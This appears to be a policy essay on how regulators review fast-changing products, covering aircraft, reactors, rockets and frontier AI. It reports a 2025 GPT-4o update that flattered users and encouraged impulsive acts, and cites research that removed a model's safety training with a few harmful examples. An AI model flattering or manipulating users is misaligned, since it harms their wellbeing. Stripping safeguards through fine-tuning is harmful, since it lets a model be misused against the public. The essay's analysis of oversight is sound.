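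The committee, whose members came mostly from industry, used the Cub to argue the opposite. A Cub with a bigger engine is still recognisably a Cub, and more thrust alone seldom requires rechecking the whole aircraft. A fixed threshold could also discourage makers from fitting safety improvements. The committee is right that thrust is a crude measure, but the same report found the guidance so vague that people sometimes failed to consider whether a change needed a new certificate.

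The problem is worse for a firm that changes its product more often. Operator B, with 400 flights a year, changes its design every ten flights. Suppose each version is 2% riskier than the one before, a difference far too small to show up in ten flights. After 40 changes, the risk would be about 2.2 times what it was at the start of the year. An inspector who compared each version only with the previous one would have approved every change.

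Comparing each version with a fixed original would solve this. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan proposed that officials deciding whether an aircraft needs a new certificate compare it with the design as first certified. A maker could move that reference point forward only by showing that the whole aircraft met every current standard, with no exceptions. The regulators also considered a fixed date after which nobody could amend a certificate, but an independent study of the costs and benefits had advised against it.

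The industry committee said in 2024 that it generally did not favour a separate reference design, but it drafted rules in case the FAA adopted one. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026), the committee recommended counting all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether a new one is significant. It also recommended no longer considering how far safety standards had advanced since the approval. The second recommendation would ignore one of the main ways an old design falls behind, which is that engineers learn more about safety while the aircraft stays the same. The FAA would have to revise its rules or guidance to adopt either one.

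Reviewing only the changes can also be slow. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the Boeing 737 MAX 7 through an amended certificate after almost a decade of review.

### One approval for many copies

A regulator can also review a design thoroughly once and then let a firm build it many times. In April 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed doing this for small reactors under rules called Part 57. According to the NRC (2026), companies could ask for approval of a whole fleet of identical reactors, and a construction permit and operating licence might take 6 to 12 months. ANS's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rules were meant for reactors of up to 100 megawatts. Many existing American reactors produce about ten times as much.

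The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let one application cover reactors of the same design at many sites. Questions the commission had settled in one licence would stay settled for similar applications, so reviewers could concentrate on what differed at each site. A company could also get a licence to build and fuel reactors in a factory.

Some invented figures show why this kind of approval appeals to high-volume operators. Suppose reviewing a reactor design costs $10 million and checking a site costs $200,000. For 100 identical reactors, the total is $30 million, or $300,000 each. If the company changes the design after every five reactors, the commission has to review 20 designs, and the total rises to $220 million, or $2.2 million each, more than seven times as much. High volume therefore favours this kind of approval only if the product stays the same. It would suit Falcon 9, which SpaceX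 flies repeatedly, far better than Starship, whose design keeps changing.

The proposal reflects this limit. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies could reuse approved elements for reactors that conform to an earlier approved application. But Part 57 would also let owners make more changes without amending their licences, and would replace full-time on-site inspectors with targeted inspections. Reactors could then drift more easily from the approved design, as aircraft have, and the commission would have fewer chances to notice.

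Identical products can also share a hidden fault. In late 2021 EDF, the company that runs France's reactors, found corrosion cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one plant. Other plants had similar pipes, and by the following spring EDF had about a dozen reactors shut for checks or repairs. A regulator who approves one design for a hundred sites needs to examine it more thoroughly than a design for a single site, because all hundred will share any mistake in it.

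As of December 2026, Part 57 still appears to be a proposal. The NRC published it in May as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and comments were due by 15 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). Part 53, a broader set of rules for advanced reactors, was already final, as Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March.

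In October the commission finalised another rule, which lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors sponsored by the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) called it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the 2025 executive order, which Part 57 would also implement. Applicants who use the data must identify any differences between the test reactor and their own that could affect safety. Makers of other fast-changing products could likewise list what is new in each version before relying on evidence about the previous one.

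### Auditing the firm

When products change too fast for any of this, a regulator can examine the firm that makes them. The FDA tried this for medical software in its Pre-Cert pilot and found that a good appraisal of the company could not replace checks on its products. The newest proposals for AI developers would combine reviews of the firm with checks on its products.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should check frontier developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being released, for instance if someone steals it.

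One proposal is to check different things on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would monitor what changes daily, such as the behaviour and settings of the live service. Every finding would come with a list of its assumptions and would expire automatically when one of them stopped being true. For example, an audit of a particular filter would lapse when the company removed the filter.

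If a developer changes its chatbot every week and an auditor tests it once a quarter, the auditor sees one version in 13. Continuous monitoring can cover the other 12, but only for problems that someone has thought to measure.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company says. They recommend it for all frontier developers, and want the most advanced ones to soon reach the next level, which gives auditors more confidential access and relies less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but they say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. So an audit today can catch an honest developer's mistakes, but might miss a determined effort to hide something.

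The plan relies on private auditors, and several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI models or insure AI companies, so they may gain from it. To address auditors' conflicts of interest, the plan would make them disclose financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and create an oversight body like the one that inspects American accounting firms. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

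Private auditors could not stop a release themselves. Their findings would matter if insurers, investors and government buyers insisted on them, or if a regulator could act on them. Regulators are the most reliable check on harm to bystanders, because customers can be happy with a product that endangers other people.

### How fast AI models change

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. That is about one release every eight weeks, though some were smaller or only slightly improved models. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1. Developers also update models between releases. OpenAI has said it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

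Outside testers have often had to work in whatever time was left before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time, but they are better at repeating known checks than at finding dangers nobody has thought of.

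The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, gives 20 working days, or four weeks, as a rough minimum for most evaluations of the gravest risks. A tester who started on GPT-5.1 on its release day and took that long would have finished the day before GPT-5.2 came out. Testers can start before release, but the developer has to give them a near-final version, and developers often keep changing a model until the last moment.

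### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI later said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Users posted replies in which it praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, which took about a day.

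OpenAI published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had begun training the model partly on whether users gave its answers a thumbs up. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery among its pre-release checks, and it released the update because the test and trial results were good.

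A change plan agreed in advance would probably have allowed this update, because it met its targets, none of which concerned flattery. Checking only the changed parts would have been difficult too. Engineers can examine an aircraft's wing and engine separately, but further training adjusts numbers throughout a neural network, so a change could affect anything the model does. An auditor might have done better, since people inside the company already knew about the testers' doubts. The auditor would have had to ask whether anyone was obliged to act on those doubts.

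OpenAI's speed helped it correct its mistake within days. A regulator who insisted on reviewing every update would have delayed the fix as well as the faulty update. A rule could avoid delaying such fixes by letting a developer return to an earlier approved version immediately and without permission, as long as it reported why.

### What the law requires when a model changes

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. They decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and must explain how they decide in a published safety framework. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and they can publish the report on the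 same day.

Under SB 53, a large developer in California both changes the product and decides whether the change matters, like an aircraft maker classifying its own changes without the FAA checking. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders notice if a company ignores them. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to compare its latest version with the original, so it could release ten small updates and truthfully say that none was substantial, even if the tenth version differed substantially from the original.

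A developer that signs the EU code must normally bring in independent evaluators for its most capable models, but it can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model qualifies only if it raises no materially different danger, it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant quick tests, and the developer knows of no difference between the two that could be expected to increase the risk.

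This works much like the FDA's comparison with the version it first cleared, and has the same advantage if the reference is always a fully tested model. If developers could use each exempted model as the reference for the next, the negligible margins would add up, as with operator B. The developer's choice of quick tests also matters a great deal, as flattery shows, because a new version can score the same on every test of chemistry or hacking and still behave differently in some way that nobody measured.

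Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a model developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if its changes used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Computing, like an aircraft's thrust, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A regulator who wants to catch dangerous changes would do better to rerun the safety tests after any further training, however little computing it used.

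Those tests could be layered, using methods already in use elsewhere. The developer would run a quick set, fixed beforehand and partly chosen by outsiders, on every update and compare the results with those of the last fully tested model. A full outside evaluation would follow any marked jump in ability, or a set period such as six months, so that the developer could not keep making small changes indefinitely without one. Auditors would check that the developer ran the tests and listened to its own testers. If testers had got access early, this would have delayed few of the releases of 2025 by much. The full evaluation matters most for a developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, because it can't withdraw them after release.

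## Regulatory capture: rules shaped by the firms they cover

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it covers instead of the public. Reviewing a changing product takes judgment. An official has to decide whether a change to an aircraft is significant, and an auditor has to decide whether an AI developer ignored its own testers. Strict rules do little good if the person applying them shares the company's view.

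A large operator may want less regulation, and persuade the regulator to check less often or to accept the company's word. Or it may want more, because a costly rule is harder on smaller rivals. Suppose a new rule makes every launch company run a safety department costing $10 million a year. Operator A, with 10 flights a year, pays $1 million a flight and may have to close. Operator B, with 400, pays $25,000 a flight. B could sensibly lobby for that rule and for lighter checks on experienced operators.

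### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. He explained that an industry with political power would want rules instead of cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas a rule can keep them out. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously.

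Stigler also tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads were good. These three factors together explained about half the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits his theory, but it also fits the explanation that states with weak roads were trying to protect them.

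This is roughly the complaint of Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Every rule leaves somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some and can always call them the captors. Carpenter and Moss want anyone alleging capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that a critic could prove it wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
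- that the industry meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition of capture "exceptionally demanding", mainly because people disagree about what the public interest is. Few cases meet it. The old airline board is thought to come closest, but even there the proof of the industry's influence has been found incomplete.

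Although the test is useful to historians, it is a poor guide for designing a regulator. Safeguards against capture don't require proof that capture has occurred, just as a company can require two signatures on a cheque without proving embezzlement.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong. Suppose a safety rule prevents $100 million of harm a year and costs firms $40 million. If lobbying weakens it until it prevents $70 million at a cost of $35 million, the public is worse off than under the original rule but still $35 million ahead. That is weak capture, and scrapping the rule would make things worse. If the rule ends up preventing only $20 million while still costing $35 million, the capture is strong, and the government should replace or abolish the rule. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong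 capture is rare and think that industries now press to weaken rules considerably more often than to extend them. Stigler wrote mostly about boards that controlled prices and entry, whereas firms covered by safety rules have less to gain from expanding the rules and more to save if they are neglected.

A useful safety rule can protect incumbents even if nobody intended it to. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval, whose costs large firms bear more easily than small innovators. Similarly, in Rogers's work on medical devices, the makers with the least experience of FDA review gained most when the agency relaxed it. Neither example shows that large firms obtained the rules to limit competition.

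### How Boeing approves its own work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every airliner, so it delegates some approvals to units inside manufacturers under its current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization. When Boeing proposes a design, the FAA decides which questions its own engineers will settle and which it will leave to Boeing's unit. Unit members study the drawings and test results and sign that the design meets the rules, and their signature counts as the FAA's. The unit can also issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that a particular aircraft is safe to operate.

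The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company, but Boeing pays its members. During the 737 MAX review, the unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 people.

The case for this arrangement is that, as Shavell points out, firms know more about their risks than regulators do. The arrangement lets the regulator use that knowledge, as long as the people who have it are free to report bad news.

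### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

Boeing had strong reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, the program that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Airlines wanted a plane their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would bring more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a member of the delegated unit agreed.

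The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS fired unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents from the Boeing unit that did certification work for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure.

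The FAA knew too little about MCAS to object. Late in development Boeing made the system about four times as powerful, letting it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but key FAA staff did not know. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the delegation scheme did not ensure that unit members were independent enough, and that FAA engineers struggled to fit oversight around their certification work.

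After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Despite this estimate, it warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first accident. China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March.

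Boeing said afterwards that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on some, according to Aviación al Día's *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX* (2021). Two were still open by mid-2026, including one to update the changed product rule, under which Boeing had certified the MAX as a version of a design first approved in 1967.

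### Deceived or captured?

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process.

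Carpenter and Moss's test helps separate regulatory capture from the other problems in the MAX affair. The public interest is easy to state, since one faulty sensor should not be able to send an airliner into a dive. But much of what happened with MCAS was deception. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. That suggests the FAA was not fully captured, because a company doesn't need to mislead a regulator that already does what it wants.

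The evidence of capture is stronger where FAA staff knew about a danger and lost the argument. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In one case, specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against fragments from a bursting engine. Boeing objected and managers sided with the company, although rudder cables played no part in either crash.

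The clearest evidence that Boeing tried to shape the rules is a 2019 New York Times report that it had lobbied for provisions in a 2018 law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. Congress passed the provisions, but the president signed the law in October 2018, a few weeks before the Lion Air crash and more than a year after the FAA had approved the MAX, so it can't have caused either MAX crash.

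Thin staffing and concealment seem to explain most of the MCAS failure, while capture probably explains some of the FAA's deference elsewhere. The distinction matters less for the design of delegated approval, because a unit member who fears losing a promotion will hide problems whether or not the regulator is captured.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and it gave the FAA a say in who could join a delegated unit. It allowed fines for supervisors who interfered with unit members, extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and reversed parts of the 2018 statute.

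The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel thought Boeing had improved its unit by reorganising it so that ordinary managers had less power over its members, but still saw room for retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and who would be laid off first.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. American safety regulators seldom cap a firm's volume because of its record. Their limits usually apply to each aircraft or each launch.

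The FAA's limit on 737 Max production held back output for a few months at most. Yamat and Funk (2025) explain in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* that investigations and a machinists' strike kept output well below the limit of 38 a month through 2024. Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025, and the FAA raised it that October. Still, the prospect of the FAA refusing an increase may have made Boeing more careful throughout.

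In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a few per cent of the price of one new 737, for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The 2020 law was supposed to prevent such pressure, but the member's objection did reach the FAA, which may be a sign that the law helped.

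### What the FAA has given back

| Date | Who issues airworthiness certificates | Limit on 737 MAX output |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FAA, for every 737 MAX | None |
| 2022 | FAA, for every 787 as well | None |
| January 2024 | No change | 38 a month |
| September 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | 38 a month |
| October 2025 | No change | 42 a month |
| May 2026 | No change | 47 a month |
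| July 2026 | Boeing, for every 737 MAX and 787 | 47 a month |

The FAA also certified the two remaining MAX models, the 737-7 in August 2026 and the 737-10 in October. For the 737-7, the FAA says its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other new or critical areas, which is a real change from the original MAX certification.

Having Boeing and the FAA certify aircraft in alternating weeks was a clever way to return that power to Boeing, because it allowed a comparison. If Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the government's, aircraft certified in Boeing's weeks should have looked different. Over eight months, the FAA found production quality comparable. But the sample was small for detecting the most serious failures. At 42 MAX aircraft a month, Boeing would have certified at most about 170 in its weeks, plus perhaps 30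 787s. By the rule of three, finding no serious defects in 200 aircraft could not rule out a rate of one in every 67. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing them.

The better argument for the change is that government certification had not caught the missing bolts. The FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years when the panel blew off, so its inspectors had passed that aircraft. Inspectors at the end of the line cannot see whether there are bolts behind a finished cabin wall. The FAA (2025) said that sharing the certificates would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. They might see missing bolts there, but that depends on the FAA sending them. The FAA has said that it will keep up its inspections and audits, but it has set no minimum number that an outsider could check.

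Boeing's Max output is still rising. *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says* (AviationPros, 2026) reported that Boeing tested its system at 47 aircraft a month, and the FAA reviewed its production lines, before the increase to that rate. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, told investors that its main factory could not reach 57 a month with its current safety and quality processes, so Boeing is opening a fourth line in Everett, Washington. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that by late November the FAA had added the Everett line to Boeing's production certificate but had not finished the audit that Boeing must pass before delivering aircraft from it.

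A sceptic might worry about the regulator's tone. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said in May that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful", and described the agency and the company as "partners" in finding problems early, according to Miami Herald's *Boeing raises 737 production to 47 per month after FAA consultation* (2026). Carpenter and Moss discuss cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's worldview without anyone bribing or threatening them. Bedford's words are consistent with that, but a sensible regulator would also say them if it wanted employees to report problems before an accident.

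### The office that licenses rockets

The FAA's space office is in a harder position because the law requires it both to protect the public and to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" the private launches it regulates. In 1982 the former astronaut Deke Slayton started a rocket company and found that about 16 federal agencies wanted a say in his launches, as O'Callaghan recounts in Aerospace America. Two years later Congress and President Reagan made one office in the Department of Transportation responsible for private launches. That office moved into the FAA in 1995.

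The FAA's *Government Promotion of Safety and Innovation in the New Space Economy* (2023), a set of answers to senators, reflects both duties. Asked about future rules for people aboard spacecraft, the agency said it wanted to regulate "in a manner that does not stifle industry innovation and growth". It also pointed out that no licensed launch or re-entry had killed or injured a member of the public.

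The FAA's commercial space office has not grown with its workload. It oversaw 26 launches in 2019 and 157 in 2024. By early 2025 it had about 160 employees and an annual budget of $42 million, less than 1% of the FAA's total, ProPublica reported. Its head, Kelvin Coleman, left that year while the Trump administration was encouraging federal employees to resign.

A shortage of inspectors at an agency that oversees running factories saves firms trouble and leaves the public exposed, but when firms need a licence before they can launch, a shortage of staff makes them wait. This explains why SpaceX, the office's most powerful critic, wrote to Congress that the office "lacks the resources" to review applications on time. A company that only wanted a weak regulator would not have asked for one with more staff. Cutting both staff and requirements, however, would shorten the wait and leave fewer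 people to notice a mistake.

In September 2024 the FAA proposed $633,000 in fines against SpaceX for two launches in 2023, alleging among other things that it had used a control room and a fuel depot before the agency approved them. Elon Musk accused the agency of "lawfare", threatened to sue it and called on its administrator, Mike Whitaker, to resign. Whitaker left on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, four years before his term was due to end. Musk, by then one of Trump's closest advisers, was running an effort to cut federal spending and regulation. At his confirmation hearing, Sean Duffy, the new transportation secretary, promised Senator Ted Cruz that he would review the penalties.

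Moriba Jah, an aerospace engineer who had served on a federal advisory committee for the space office, told ProPublica that this was one of the most significant conflicts of interest he had seen. Trump said if a conflict arose "we won't let him go near it", and his press secretary said Musk would excuse himself if necessary. Musk and SpaceX did not answer ProPublica's questions.

Musk campaigned publicly against the office, which meets most of Carpenter and Moss's third condition. It is much less certain that he caused the changes that followed. He left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled openly with Trump in June. In August Trump signed an executive order that told the transportation department to cut back launch reviews and put a political appointee in charge of the space office. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House science committee, had wanted faster licensing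 to compete with China. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, told ProPublica that streamlining had support in both parties, though she also wanted "a traffic cop". Voters had elected a president who promised deregulation, and Carpenter and Moss are reluctant to call that capture.

The same caution applies to the June 2026 memo that ended the yearly cap on aircraft exposed to launches. It came just before SpaceX's stock-market listing, which looks bad, but nobody has produced evidence that the company asked for the change. Because the FAA made the change in an internal memo, it did not have to publish a draft, invite objections or answer them, so outsiders have little evidence either way.

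### What capture argues against

People on every side of the dispute over high-volume operators cite capture. Critics of basing review on reputation can argue that established firms have the most contact with officials and the most former colleagues among them, so lighter review for a good name will go to the well connected. The 737 MAX case supports this argument, because Boeing's long experience helped persuade the FAA to delegate so much to it. The FAA's own record was excellent, as the inspector general acknowledged, so nobody had a reason to interfere.

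Others blame discretion. If an official can decide case by case how closely to review a company, the company needs to persuade only that official. Rules that apply automatically leave firms fewer decisions to influence, though firms can still lobby when Congress or the agency writes them.

Followers of Stigler draw a third conclusion, that heavier review is itself the danger because the largest firms will end up shaping it. Opponents of AI safety bills make this charge against the large developers. The argument is stronger for rules with a high fixed cost, like operator B's $10 million safety department. It is weaker for rules that apply only above a certain size, such as the FAA's proposal for drone fleets of more than 100, because they would not cover a start-up. It hardly applies to Boeing, which weakened review because it wanted less checking, so abolishing review would go further in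 the direction the company wanted.

These arguments are partly compatible. A regulator can set demanding rules, spare small firms with little capacity for harm, and leave officials few chances to make exceptions for large ones.

### Protections that have a record

Fixed triggers make concessions visible, but how firm they are depends on the procedure for changing them. The 2020 law barred the FAA from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing had not finished the 737-7 and 737-10 in time and needed Congress to lift the deadline. Congress did, but in return it required safety improvements across the MAX family, including an additional check on the sensor readings that had misled MCAS. The yearly cap on aircraft near launches was also a fixed number, but the FAA could end it without asking Congress.

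Separating promotion from safety regulation has a more mixed history. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 so that the agency promoting nuclear power would no longer license it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected royalties from offshore drilling and policed its safety. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan, in a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that pro-industry pressure on that agency had also come from voters and elected legislators, who had given it potentially incompatible aims. Reorganisation can't remove that pressure. Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote air commerce in 1996, but that didn't prevent the failures in its oversight of the 737 MAX two decades later. In 2024 an advisory committee recommended moving the space office out of the FAA, mainly to get it more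 attention and perhaps more money. The office would keep its duty to promote the industry unless Congress also rewrote the statute.

The evidence for publishing findings is better. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that when OSHA issued a press release about a serious violation, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations at later inspections. OSHA would have needed about 210 extra inspections to get the same effect. Publicity also seems to make regulators stricter. Moss and Carpenter describe a study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, which found that mine-safety officials enforced more aggressively after highly publicised disasters, though political appointees also affected enforcement. Routine publication, like the colours that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives each reactor, seems preferable to relying on disasters for publicity.

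A second regulator can also help. Moss and Carpenter cite theorists who expect dividing authority to make collusion harder, and others who warn that it can leave each agency with less expertise. The grounding of the MAX supports dividing authority. After the crashes, officials in China and Europe, who had no stake in Boeing's success, grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still saying it had no basis to do so. Europe's regulator then did its own review before it let the MAX fly again.

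Independent investigators probably have the best record. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but approves no aircraft, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. Within five weeks of the Alaska Airlines accident, it published its finding that the bolts were missing. Its chair then told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied records of the work on the panel. The board can't order anyone to act, but the FAA would have found it awkward to ignore its findings.

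Rocket companies mostly investigate their own accidents. In a 2023 review, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that operators had led 49 of 50 investigations of launch accidents since 2000. It urged the FAA to evaluate whether this worked and to set criteria for when a company may lead, and the transportation department agreed. The FAA defended the practice to senators by noting that the faults that ended Starship's first flight did not recur on the second, which it said "validates the FAA model". Those two flights were fair evidence, but the similar explosions of Flights 7 and 8 weaken it.

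An outside team can know as much as the company. When the safety board investigates an airliner crash, the manufacturer supplies engineers to help establish the facts, but the board writes the conclusions. Congress or the FAA could adopt the same arrangement for launches and make it automatic whenever debris falls outside the planned area or forces aircraft to divert. SpaceX could still investigate failures that harm only the company itself.

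## Which AI developers should face stricter review

A company that wants to launch a rocket has to apply for a licence, so the FAA always knows whom to review. Most AI developers don't apply to any regulator, so legislators who want to watch the riskiest ones have to describe them in advance, and nobody can directly measure how much harm a developer could do to outsiders.

Most laws count something easier, usually the number of calculations used to train a model, and apply above a set number called a compute threshold. The calculations are measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication, and most American rules set the threshold at 10^26, or 100 trillion trillion. Some rules add a test of the company's size. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) supports requiring both.

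### The triggers compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or one the European Commission designates | Test the model, reduce its gravest risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, with most duties reserved for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and release reports, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
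| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same | The same, plus outside audits of large developers | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | More than 10^26 FLOP, with duties that rise with the developer's size | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, and for the largest, hire licensed verifiers | Introduced in July, not passed |
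| Senate talks | The most advanced models, with no figure yet | Design products to prevent catastrophes | Stalled in September |
| ARI's proposal | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million a year spent on training | Meet federal safety standards, undergo government examinations, report on the automation of AI research | Proposal |

The state laws are so alike that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. They are aimed at disasters. The New Republic reports that California defines "catastrophic risk" as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The laws require developers to make disclosures rather than get permission. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed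 rules can.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes it as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act. An under secretary of commerce would write the rules, license the verifiers and adjust the compute threshold as the technology changed. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the package's requirement of an independent assessment is stricter than the EU's approach to products, which relies on the maker's own declaration. An earlier draft by the same two members would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

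Senators discussed stronger rules, under which companies would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and the government could block the release of certain models (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). A company could challenge a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Whatever the next Congress passes will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

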